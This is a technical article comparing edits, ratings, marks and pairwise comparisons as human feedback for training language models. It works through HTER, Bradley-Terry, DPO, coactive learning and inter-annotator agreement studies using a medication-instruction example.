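# Edits versus Comparisons as Human Feedback on AI Outputs

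## Edits, marks and comparisons as feedback

Human feedback on AI outputs is any judgement or correction that people give on what a model has produced. Developers use it to measure how good a model is and to train the model further. The best-known form is the comparison, in which a person reads two or more responses to the same request and picks the best one. In an edit, a person corrects a single response. Ratings, which score one response, and marks, which label a passage of it as good or bad, fall between the two. Anyone who builds or oversees an AI system has to choose among these forms and would like the most reliable one. But "reliable" has at least four meanings here, and which form is most reliable can depend on the meaning used.

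Language models need such feedback because they first learn to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that models with only this training often make up facts or ignore the request. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

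Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

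Among the open questions in the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal and that they "could have labelers edit model responses to make them better", though they did not try it. Translation researchers had long been working with edits, because professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch (post-editing), and counting the corrections is an old way to grade machine translation.

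Some developers have since combined edits and comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose between responses from two models and rated how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-level scale. They could then improve the chosen response, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. As a result, part of the data has three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

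### One instruction, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a pharmacy has a model restate the instructions on medicine packets for patients. The source reads "Take two tablets a day, not with alcohol". Response A is "Take two tablets a day". Response B is "Take four tablets a day". Both leave out the warning, and B also doubles the dose.

An annotator who compares the two responses correctly picks A, but her choice records only that A is better than B. It doesn't show that the dose decided it, or that a patient who follows A might still drink alcohol with the tablets. This hardly matters when the responses are five words long, since a developer can read them himself, but it matters a good deal when they are long. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that an overall preference does not show which parts of a long text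 contain which errors, and that people find it hard to compare texts with different mixtures of faults. Ties are even less informative. If both responses had given the right dose and no warning, the annotator might have declared no preference. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) note in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* that a tie does not show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

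A rating avoids that problem, because the annotator scores each response by itself. Kreutzer and colleagues used a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", while Ouyang and colleagues used a seven-point scale and added yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response makes things up. Our annotator might give A a 3 out of 5 and B a 1, recording that neither is good enough. But annotators use the scale differently, and one may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for this by standardising each rater's scores, subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by the spread. Their raters also found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other, and to score long sentences with few but essential errors. B poses a similar difficulty even though it is short, because four of its five words are fine.

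To mark B, the annotator highlights "four". This shows the developer where the error is, but not what should replace it. The annotator can't mark the missing warning this way, because there are no words to highlight. In *Correct Me If You Can*, by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), annotators who marked errors in machine translations could not flag omissions or wrong word order, and asked for a way to do so. Wu and colleagues had annotators attach an error type to each passage they marked. Their annotators could also label a whole response as incomplete, and then pointed to the sentences in the source material that it should have used. Under that scheme, both A and B would be labeled incomplete.

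An edit can show where each error is and how to fix it. A careful annotator changes B to "Take two tablets a day, not with alcohol", which corrects the dose and adds the missing warning. A hasty annotator notices only the wrong dose and changes "four" to "two", so her edited response is identical to A and still lacks the warning. We can't tell from the edited text whether an annotator checked and approved the words she left alone or never looked at them.

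An editor may also over-edit, changing more than the draft needs and making it look worse than it was. One of the translators in the 2020 study replaced a good German "it was" with a more laboured phrase while fixing a real mistake two words later.

Not every response is worth editing, either. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia had one group of annotators criticize model responses and another group edit the responses to address the criticism. They left out responses that most annotators had found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those found not helpful at all, because an editor would have had to rewrite them from scratch. Edits are therefore feedback on drafts of middling quality, such as B, which has one wrong word and one omission.

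The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) classifies feedback by whether it evaluates or corrects, and by whether it concerns the whole output or a segment. In this scheme, comparisons and ratings evaluate the whole output, marks evaluate a segment, and edits correct the output, usually segment by segment and with more effort.

### How to measure an edit

The usual measure of an edit is the edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn the draft into the edited response, relative to the length of the text. In translation research its standard form is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. A fluent speaker edits the machine's output until it reads well and has the right meaning, and a program then counts the changes:

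$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{fewest edits from the draft to the edited response}}{\text{length of the reference text in words}}$$

HTER measures the share of the text that a person had to change. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit. Moving a run of words also counts as one edit, regardless of how many words are in it or how far they move.

If we divide by the length of the edited response, the hasty edit of B scores 1/5, or 0.2, for one replacement in a text of five words. The full repair scores 4/8, or 0.5, for one replacement and three insertions ("not", "with", "alcohol"). Snover and colleagues would get slightly different figures. They count punctuation marks as words, so the comma adds one to both the number of edits and the length. They also divide by the average length of reference translations that other people wrote independently, because otherwise an annotator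 could lower the score by writing a longer text.

Having a person make the edits helps because many different wordings can be correct. Snover and colleagues give an example of a fluent machine translation that lacks only the word "American" but would need four edits to match an independently written thirteen-word reference. A human editor would leave most of it unchanged. Across their test sentences, the measured error rate was a third lower when they compared translations with human-edited versions instead of the four existing references.

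The tablet example shows two weaknesses. Every word edit counts equally, so replacing "four" with "two" counts the same as replacing "a" with "each". The score also depends on the editor's diligence. B looks like a much better draft when the annotator overlooks the warning (0.2) than when the annotator notices it (0.5). Snover and colleagues guarded against this by having other annotators check the edited sentences without seeing the machine's version. The scores went up because the first editors had tended to err in the machine's favour.

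### How a model learns from each kind

Comparisons need a model of the person who makes them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that people pick the higher-scoring response more often the further it is ahead:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

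Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that a person chooses A is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores until the choices people made become as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Suppose that leaving out the alcohol warning lowers a response's score by a fixed amount. A and B both leave it out, so that amount cancels, and a reward model trained on this pair learns something about doses but nothing about warnings. To learn about warnings, it would need another pair in which only one response has the warning.

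Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no such model, only a response worth imitating. For a target response $y^*$ with words $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, training maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the language model gives to each next word. Put plainly, the model practises writing the target word by word. The target can be an answer that a person wrote from scratch or an edited response. SFT treats all of it as correct, so the hasty edit teaches the model to stop before the warning just as firmly as it teaches the right dose.

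Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on human feedback, which is to get high scores without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The best possible model under that aim has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the score gives

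$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to $x$, so it vanishes when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two language models, with $y_w$ for the better response and $y_l$ for the worse:

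$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $s(y)$ is the language model's implicit score for a response $y$, and both probabilities are for the same request $x$. Minimising the loss makes the better response more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was under the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the language model close to the reference model.

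Training can use marks as weights on individual words. *Correct Me If You Can* trains the model on its own draft, with a weight of +0.5 on each word the annotator accepted and −0.5 on each word she marked as wrong. For B, that makes "four" less likely and the other words more likely, but it doesn't show the model what should replace "four".

An edit can be used in several of these methods at once. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses, which have different learning guarantees. The edited response can serve as a target for SFT. It can also be paired with the draft for DPO, assuming the editor preferred the edited version. Finally, reinforcement learning can try to reduce the edit distance. The full repair of B therefore provides a sentence to imitate, a preference for that sentence over "Take four tablets a day", and an edit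 distance of 0.5 by the measure above. A comparison of A with B yields only a pair, and neither response has the warning. Misra and colleagues also stress that user edits accumulate without anyone paying for them, since people who use a writing or coding assistant correct its output for their own purposes.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Agreement is the meaning that statisticians usually have in mind: do different people, or the same person on two occasions, give the same feedback on the same item? Raw percentages flatter the annotators, because some matches happen by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

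$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. They disagree on 40% of the items, but because 14 of their 20 answers are zeros, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 44%, so alpha is only 0.095. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

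Alpha works on categories and numbers, but an edit is text. To put edits and marks on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each to the share of words that the annotator had changed or marked. This is sensible, but it discards which words were changed and what replaced them. If one person changes "four" to "two" in B, and another only changes "Take" to "Swallow", both have edited one word in five, so they agree on this measure even though only the first changed the dose.

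Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so error-catching has to be measured separately from agreement. If ten annotators all make the hasty edit, they agree perfectly, but all ten have missed the warning. Missed errors are harder to define in a comparison, because an annotator who notices that both responses lack the warning has no way to record it. Preference can also conflict with error-catching. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted faults in responses and had models revise them, with or without feedback from a user. The revisions made with feedback fixed the faults more often. Yet for the larger model, a judge comparing whole responses consistently preferred the revisions made without feedback.

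The third question is whether a signal points to a better answer, since a consistent and accurate signal may still do little to improve the response. A good edit supplies the warning, which comparisons between A and B cannot do, however many people make them. The hasty edit only produces A, which the comparison had already picked, and some edits make the response worse. In the early work on HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found that editors often ignored the criticism they were meant to act on and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing.

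Learnability, finally, is whether training on the feedback improves the model. Kreutzer and colleagues separated this from agreement in their 2018 study of ratings and comparisons, where they asked how closely a trained model could reproduce the human scores. The two are loosely connected, since contradictory labels are hard to learn from. In the later study of marks and edits, annotators agreed less about marks, but training on them still improved a translation system. A model can also learn poorly from careful human work. None of the human editors for HelpSteer3 returned a draft unchanged, but a model trained on their edits by SFT did so in a substantial fraction of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned a shortcut, because editors keep most of a draft and copying it gets most of the words right.

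## What theory says can be learned from edits and from comparisons

The hasty edit of the pharmacy instructions fixed the dose but did not add the missing warning. A model could correctly learn from this edit that the new sentence is better than the old one, but it could also wrongly learn that the new sentence is the best one available. The conclusions a model can safely draw depend on what we assume about the person who made the edit, and theorists have worked out what follows from several such assumptions.

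### What the person could have chosen

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. People tend to choose options with high scores:

$$P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\kappa r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the score of option $c$, and $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and $\kappa = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

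Kinds of feedback differ in their option sets, meaning the options a person chooses from. Someone who compares two responses chooses between those two, while someone who demonstrates a task chooses, in effect, among all the ways of doing it. Jeon and colleagues describe two versions of a correction to a robot. If a person pushes a robot arm onto a different path, her options are all the pushes she could have given it. If she supplies an improved path, her options are just that path and the robot's own.

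We can read the hasty edit as a choice between two responses or among three. Suppose a model is unsure whether the warning matters. If it does, the complete instruction scores 2, the one without the warning scores 0, and the one with the wrong dose scores −2. If it doesn't, the complete instruction scores 0 and the other scores stay the same. When the editor can choose only between the draft with the wrong dose and her edit without the warning, the probability that she chooses her edit is 88% whether or not the warning matters, so the model learns nothing about the warning. When she could have written any of the three, that probability is 12% if the warning matters and 47% if it doesn't. The model then infers that the warning probably doesn't matter, because she could have added it and didn't.

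Assuming a large option set is risky because nobody observes the set, so the learner may get it wrong. But if the assumption is right, a choice from a larger set carries more information. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a robot crosses a grid with a rug. A comparison of two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not that she wants it to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, because she could have demonstrated a path that stopped short of the goal.

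They also simulated a learner that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons and always got error-free answers. Demonstrations were more useful at the start, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. A full rewrite of a response is much like a demonstration, but a one-word fix is like one only if the editor could not have improved the rest of the draft.

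### Learning from slight improvements

The cautious reading, that the edited response beats the draft, is often enough. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, study a system that proposes something, receives a slightly better version from the user, and updates itself. Corrections to a machine translation are one of their examples. The user does not have to find the best response $y^*$. Her edited response $\bar{y}$ only has to close some fixed share $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft $y$ and the best response:

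$$U(\bar{y}) - U(y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(y^*) - U(y)\big) - \xi$$

$U$ is the value of a response to the user, and $\xi \ge 0$ is slack for edits that fall short. Suppose the complete instruction has a value of 10, the one without the warning 6, and the one with the wrong dose 0. The hasty edit then raises the value from 0 to 6, which closes 60% of the gap.

Their algorithm scores a response by adding up weighted features, and proposes the response with the highest score. After each edit it adds the features of the edited response to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. Regret is the value the user loses because she gets the draft instead of the best response. Over $T$ rounds, the average regret is at most

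$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the feature vectors and $w_*$ holds the user's true weights. If every edit closes its share of the gap, the first term is zero, and four times as many rounds halve the bound. The reason is that the total improvement from all the edits can't exceed $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$. If the drafts stayed bad, the user would make a large improvement in every round and the total would break that limit. So the drafts have to get better.

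Small edits therefore slow learning by a constant factor, $1/\alpha$, but regret still falls at the same rate. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate in general, even when the user always returns the best response.

An editor with a permanent blind spot, who never adds the warning, leaves "Take two tablets a day" as it is and closes none of the remaining gap of 4. The slack has to make up the difference every time. If the model keeps writing that sentence, the first term of the bound comes to 4, the whole gap, so the guarantee holds even if the model omits the warning forever. The learner can also have a blind spot. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends the method because the original assumes that user and learner both have the complete set of features. If no feature records whether a response mentions alcohol, no number of edits will teach the model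 to mention it.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's corrections improve on what they were given, using data from 16 students who had answered questions with a search engine. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, and other people judged the relevance of the results. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks left the ranking unchanged. Clicks are a much cruder signal than edits, and the tasks were short, but the evidence does come from people.

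In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extend the guarantee from weighted features to any method that learns from pairs, including DPO. The remaining regret depends on how well that method learns to rank the pairs. They also explain why an edit can be more useful than a comparison between two of the model's own responses. In the usual set-up, the model has to produce the better response by chance. If it writes the complete instruction 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will contain it, and the model can't learn about the warning from the rest. An editor can add the warning immediately. In their experiments on three standard benchmarks, models learned faster from improved responses than from comparisons between two samples, even when the improvements were weak or noisy.

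### From edits to the Bradley-Terry formula

Misra and colleagues need a model of the editor to analyse all three uses of an edit (as a comparison, a target and a cost). They write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that a user who sees the draft $y$ for the request $x$ turns it into $y'$. Leaving the draft alone counts as an edit with $y' = y$.

Their ideal model has the form we met in the derivation of DPO. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the one that wrote the drafts, and the score is the negative of the cost $c(x,y)$, the expected edit distance for a response:

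$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The central assumption is what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

In words, if the ideal model is twice as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, then given equally many drafts of each, users turn $y$ into $y'$ twice as often as they turn $y'$ into $y$. Statisticians call this condition detailed balance.

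The Bradley-Terry formula follows in a few steps. Suppose the data contain a pair made up of $y$ and $y'$. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the reverse happened. The probability that $y'$ is the edited response, and so counts as the better one, is

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

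(leaving out $x$). By the balance equation, we can replace $q(y' \mid y)$ with $\pi_*(y')$ and $q(y \mid y')$ with $\pi_*(y)$, since only their ratio matters. Dividing everything by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')$ and inserting the form of the ideal model gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y')/\beta} + e^{-c(y)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

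A response's hidden score is its negative expected edit cost divided by $\beta$. Misra and colleagues omit the division by $\beta$ in their main text but correctly include it in their appendix proof. The two formulas agree only if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a cost difference of 0.2, the correct formula gives an 88% probability of preferring the response with the lower edit cost, while the shortened one gives 55%.

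### A balanced editor and a blind one

In the pharmacy example, response A is "Take two tablets a day" and response B is "Take four tablets a day". Let C be the complete instruction with the warning. Suppose the ideal model writes C with probability 0.6, A with 0.3 and B with 0.1. An editor who sees one of the three considers replacing it with one of the other two, each chosen with probability 1/2. She accepts the change if the new response has a higher ideal probability. If it has a lower one, she accepts with probability equal to the new response's ideal probability divided by the draft's. Otherwise she keeps the draft.

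| Draft | Ends as C | Ends as A | Ends as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (complete) | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| A (no warning) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B (wrong dose) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The balance equation holds for every pair. She turns A into C with probability 1/2 and C into A with probability 1/4, a ratio of 2, which equals 0.6/0.3. For B and C the ratio is 1/2 to 1/12, or 6, and for B and A it is 1/2 to 1/6, or 3. These also equal the ratios of the ideal probabilities.

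The equation holds only if the editor sometimes makes mistakes. Here, she deletes the warning from a complete instruction one time in four. Someone who always turned A into C and never did the reverse would be a better editor, but the equation would not hold for her, because her ratio would be infinite instead of 2.

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the editor produces the best response with at least some probability $\gamma > 0$. Here she reaches C with probability 2/3 from C and 1/2 from A or B, so $\gamma = 1/2$. From the two assumptions they prove a contraction lemma:

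$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_* \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

The left side is the distance between the edited responses and the ideal, and the right side contains the distance between the drafts and the ideal. Total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The proof uses two facts. First, editing leaves the ideal mixture unchanged, because as many responses move from A to C as from C to A, and the same is true of the other pairs. Second, at least a share $\gamma$ of drafts end up as C regardless of which response they start as, so that share can't contribute to the distance.

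Suppose the model's drafts are 20% C, 30% A and 50% B, a distance of 0.4 from the ideal. After one round of editing, 53% are C, 40% are A and 7% are B. This reduces the distance to 0.1, a larger drop than the lemma guarantees. If the model learned to write responses in these proportions and the editor edited them again, the distance would fall to about 0.01. Misra and colleagues analyse a procedure like this, which alternates between collecting edits and imitating them, and show that its average regret goes to zero.

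An editor who never notices that the warning is missing still edits between A and B as before, but she never turns either into C, and she leaves C alone. Her chance of reaching the best response from A or B is 0, so $\gamma = 0$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ is 1. In the example, her edits turn many Bs into As, but still only 20% of the responses have the warning, and the distance stays at 0.4 however many rounds we run. This is the case that matters in practice, since real editors miss errors.

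### How much data each use needs

For each of the three uses, Misra and colleagues prove how many edits are enough to bring a model within a chosen error of the ideal. In all three results, halving the error takes about four times as many edits. The other terms in the bounds differ a great deal.

SFT needs the fewest assumptions about the data, but it learns to imitate the edited responses, which may fall short of the ideal. More data can't remove that shortfall. With the balanced editor and the drafts above, a perfectly trained model would write the complete instruction 53% of the time, not 60%. The shortfall is small if the drafts were already close to the ideal or if the editor often reaches the best response from any draft. With the blind editor, the theorem that provides the guarantee for imitation no longer applies, and even if it did, its formula would not guarantee any improvement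 over the original drafts.

DPO has no such floor. With enough edits it can reach the ideal even if most edits are partial, because it needs only the direction of the improvement. But the pairs must cover the differences that matter between the models it might learn, and DPO needs more edits as this coverage gets worse. The blind editor produces pairs of A and B but none with C, so her pairs contain no information about the warning. If she also sometimes deleted the warning to shorten the text, every pair of A and C would favour A.

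The editor's strength does not appear in the DPO bound, and Misra and colleagues take this to mean that DPO is more robust to weak editors. I would not rely on this conclusion too heavily, because the proof treats the edited responses as if the editor had drawn them from the ideal model without regard to the draft. The balance equation does not imply this. For example, our balanced editor turns A into B one time in six, while the ideal model produces B one time in ten. The example of a balanced editor in their appendix does ignore the draft completely, but an editor whose changes stay close to the draft produces different pairs, and the coverage then depends on her.

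Learning from the edit distance doesn't require the balance equation. A model first learns to predict a response's edit distance, and reinforcement learning then optimizes for a low predicted distance, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. This works well if the distance is simple to predict and the reference model already writes good responses fairly often. The second condition holds when the average squared ratio of ideal to reference probabilities is small. This average is about 2 for the drafts above, but would be at least 36 if the complete instruction made up only 1% of them.

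As with HTER, an error that the editor misses carries no penalty. Reinforcement learning would therefore make the model very good at writing what the editor does not change. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) also treats the expert's effort as the quantity to minimise, in a setting where experts make only small local improvements. That is a sensible goal for saving the expert's time, but less effort does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

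### A test with strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on two writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant summarises documents in one task and writes emails from notes in the other. A simulated user then edits the results to suit hidden preferences that depend on the type of document. For example, the user wants bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. The assistant sees the document but isn't told its type.

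PRELUDE, a framework from Gao and colleagues, uses edits without any training. A language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain an edit, such as "bullet points", and adds it to the prompt when a similar document comes up. Users can read and correct these descriptions. Gao and colleagues tested this method, which they call CIPHER, with GPT-4 playing the user, and it led to less editing than the alternatives they tried. GPT-4 first judged whether a response met the user's preferences and edited it only if it didn't, because when asked to edit directly, it changed even satisfactory responses.

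For their own test, Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, acted as the user. A "strong" user edited each response to satisfy all the hidden preferences, while a "weak" user satisfied only some of them, picked at random each time. After training, the researchers tested every model with the strong user on 200 new cases. The table gives the mean edit distance relative to response length, so lower is better.

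| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results for summaries fit the theory well, since imitation helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user, 0.83 against 0.93, but the SFT figure varied by 0.19 across three runs. When the researchers tested the same models with a different language model as the user, SFT did slightly better, 0.77 against 0.78. For emails, DPO beat SFT with both kinds of user, and its results barely depended on which kind supplied the edits.

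DPO trained on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training at all, which the theory does not predict. This may be partly because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetitions before measuring, but a model that repeats itself like this has not learned what it was meant to learn from its training pairs.

Combining the signals by adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss worked best for summaries, bringing the edit distance down to 0.21 with the strong user and 0.36 with the weak one. But for emails with the weak user, it was barely better than no training. The last method in the table keeps several trained models and gradually shifts to whichever needs the least editing from the current user. It was never the best method but was always close, and its largest gap from the best was about as small as the combined loss's.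 The researchers did not test reinforcement learning on the edit cost.

All of these users were language models with a fixed list of preferences, which limits what we can conclude about people from the results. The weak user ignores different preferences each time, so every preference shows up somewhere in the training data. But if an editor always overlooks the same kind of error, their edits will contain no corrections of it for a model to learn from.

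### When no set of scores fits the comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model of ordinary comparisons also makes an assumption, that each response has a single score. This can be tested because it implies that the odds multiply. If people prefer C to A by 3 to 1 and A to B by 5 to 1, they must prefer C to B by 15 to 1. The pairs from our balanced editor have exactly these odds, so they pass the test.

People's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. For example, among three responses that differ in length, accuracy and tone, two thirds of people might prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, even though people actually split two to one.

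Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, training recovers the true choice probabilities if they fit the Bradley-Terry form. If they don't, it recovers the closest probabilities that do, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So when the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong, the scores depend partly on which responses the developer chose to compare. In a synthetic experiment with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 when it didn't. The scores were close to the best possible ones in both cases.

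Even when the assumption holds, the comparisons have to link the responses that matter. Pukdee and colleagues measure this as "connectivity" and show that accuracy depends on both connectivity and the size of the score differences. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on general instruction-following. Two datasets about harmless or safe behaviour had large score differences but low connectivity to the test, and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A dataset with smaller score differences but much higher connectivity reached 78%. The dataset that matched the test gave the highest accuracy, 82%.

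Pukdee and colleagues also warn about pairs in which the better response is an edited version of the worse one. The Bradley-Terry form is guaranteed if the better and worse responses to a request are produced independently, but an edited response depends on its draft. The balanced editor's pairs still fit, but only because of how she edits. Suppose another editor adds the warning to A no more readily than she deletes it from C, but notices that it is missing from B because the strange dose makes her recheck the packet. The odds could then be 1 to 1 for C over A, 5 to 1 for A over B and 15 to 1 for C over B. Since 1 times 5 is not 15, no set of scores fits, and DPO trained on her edits would misestimate how much the warning matters.

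## How consistently people edit, mark and compare

The theories in the last section allow for inconsistent people, but we need experiments to measure how inconsistent people are. The two most useful here are from Heidelberg University. Kreutzer and colleagues had people compare and rate translations in 2018, and correct and mark translations in 2020. Both studies used machine translations of TED talks and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

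| Feedback | Study | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2018 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Ratings | 2018 | 0.23 (0.28 standardised) | 0.40 |
| Edits | 2020 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Marks | 2020 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The two experiments don't support the conclusion that edits are about twice as reliable as comparisons, although these figures might suggest it.

### Comparing and rating translations

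Kreutzer and colleagues began their 2018 study after a translation system for an online shop learned nothing useful from 148,000 star ratings by the shop's users. They suspected that the ratings were too unreliable and wanted to know whether comparisons would be better.

The researchers translated German transcripts into English with two systems, one general and one adapted to TED talks. They picked 400 pairs of translations that were about equally long but differed a lot in quality, according to an automatic measure. Fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or declared no preference. Sixteen students rated the same 800 translations one at a time on the five-point scale. A quarter of the items came up twice so that the researchers could also measure how consistent each student's judgments were.

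People agreed with each other almost equally on both tasks. They seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but individuals varied so much that a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The students found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

Everyone preferred a translation with "multicellular communities" to one with "multi-tent communities", but the students split almost evenly between two clumsy sentences about pension plans, one with "offered the people something" and the other with "offered people anything". One of the translations whose ratings varied most was "Find out how you would survive", which is good English but leaves out the whole second sentence of the German, about habits that players had kept from a game. Some raters evidently penalized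 the omission much more than others, as annotators might with the missing alcohol warning in our pharmacy example.

Kreutzer and colleagues then tried to raise agreement by discarding data. When they removed the raters who were least consistent with themselves, agreement rose to 0.51 on standardised ratings, with 8 of 16 raters left, and to 0.39 on comparisons, with 5 of 14 left. They also tried keeping all the raters and removing the translations whose judgments varied most. With at least 70% of the items left, agreement was 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons. Which method had higher agreement therefore depended on the kind of filtering. Filtering by item is also somewhat circular, since removing the items people disagree about is bound to raise agreement.

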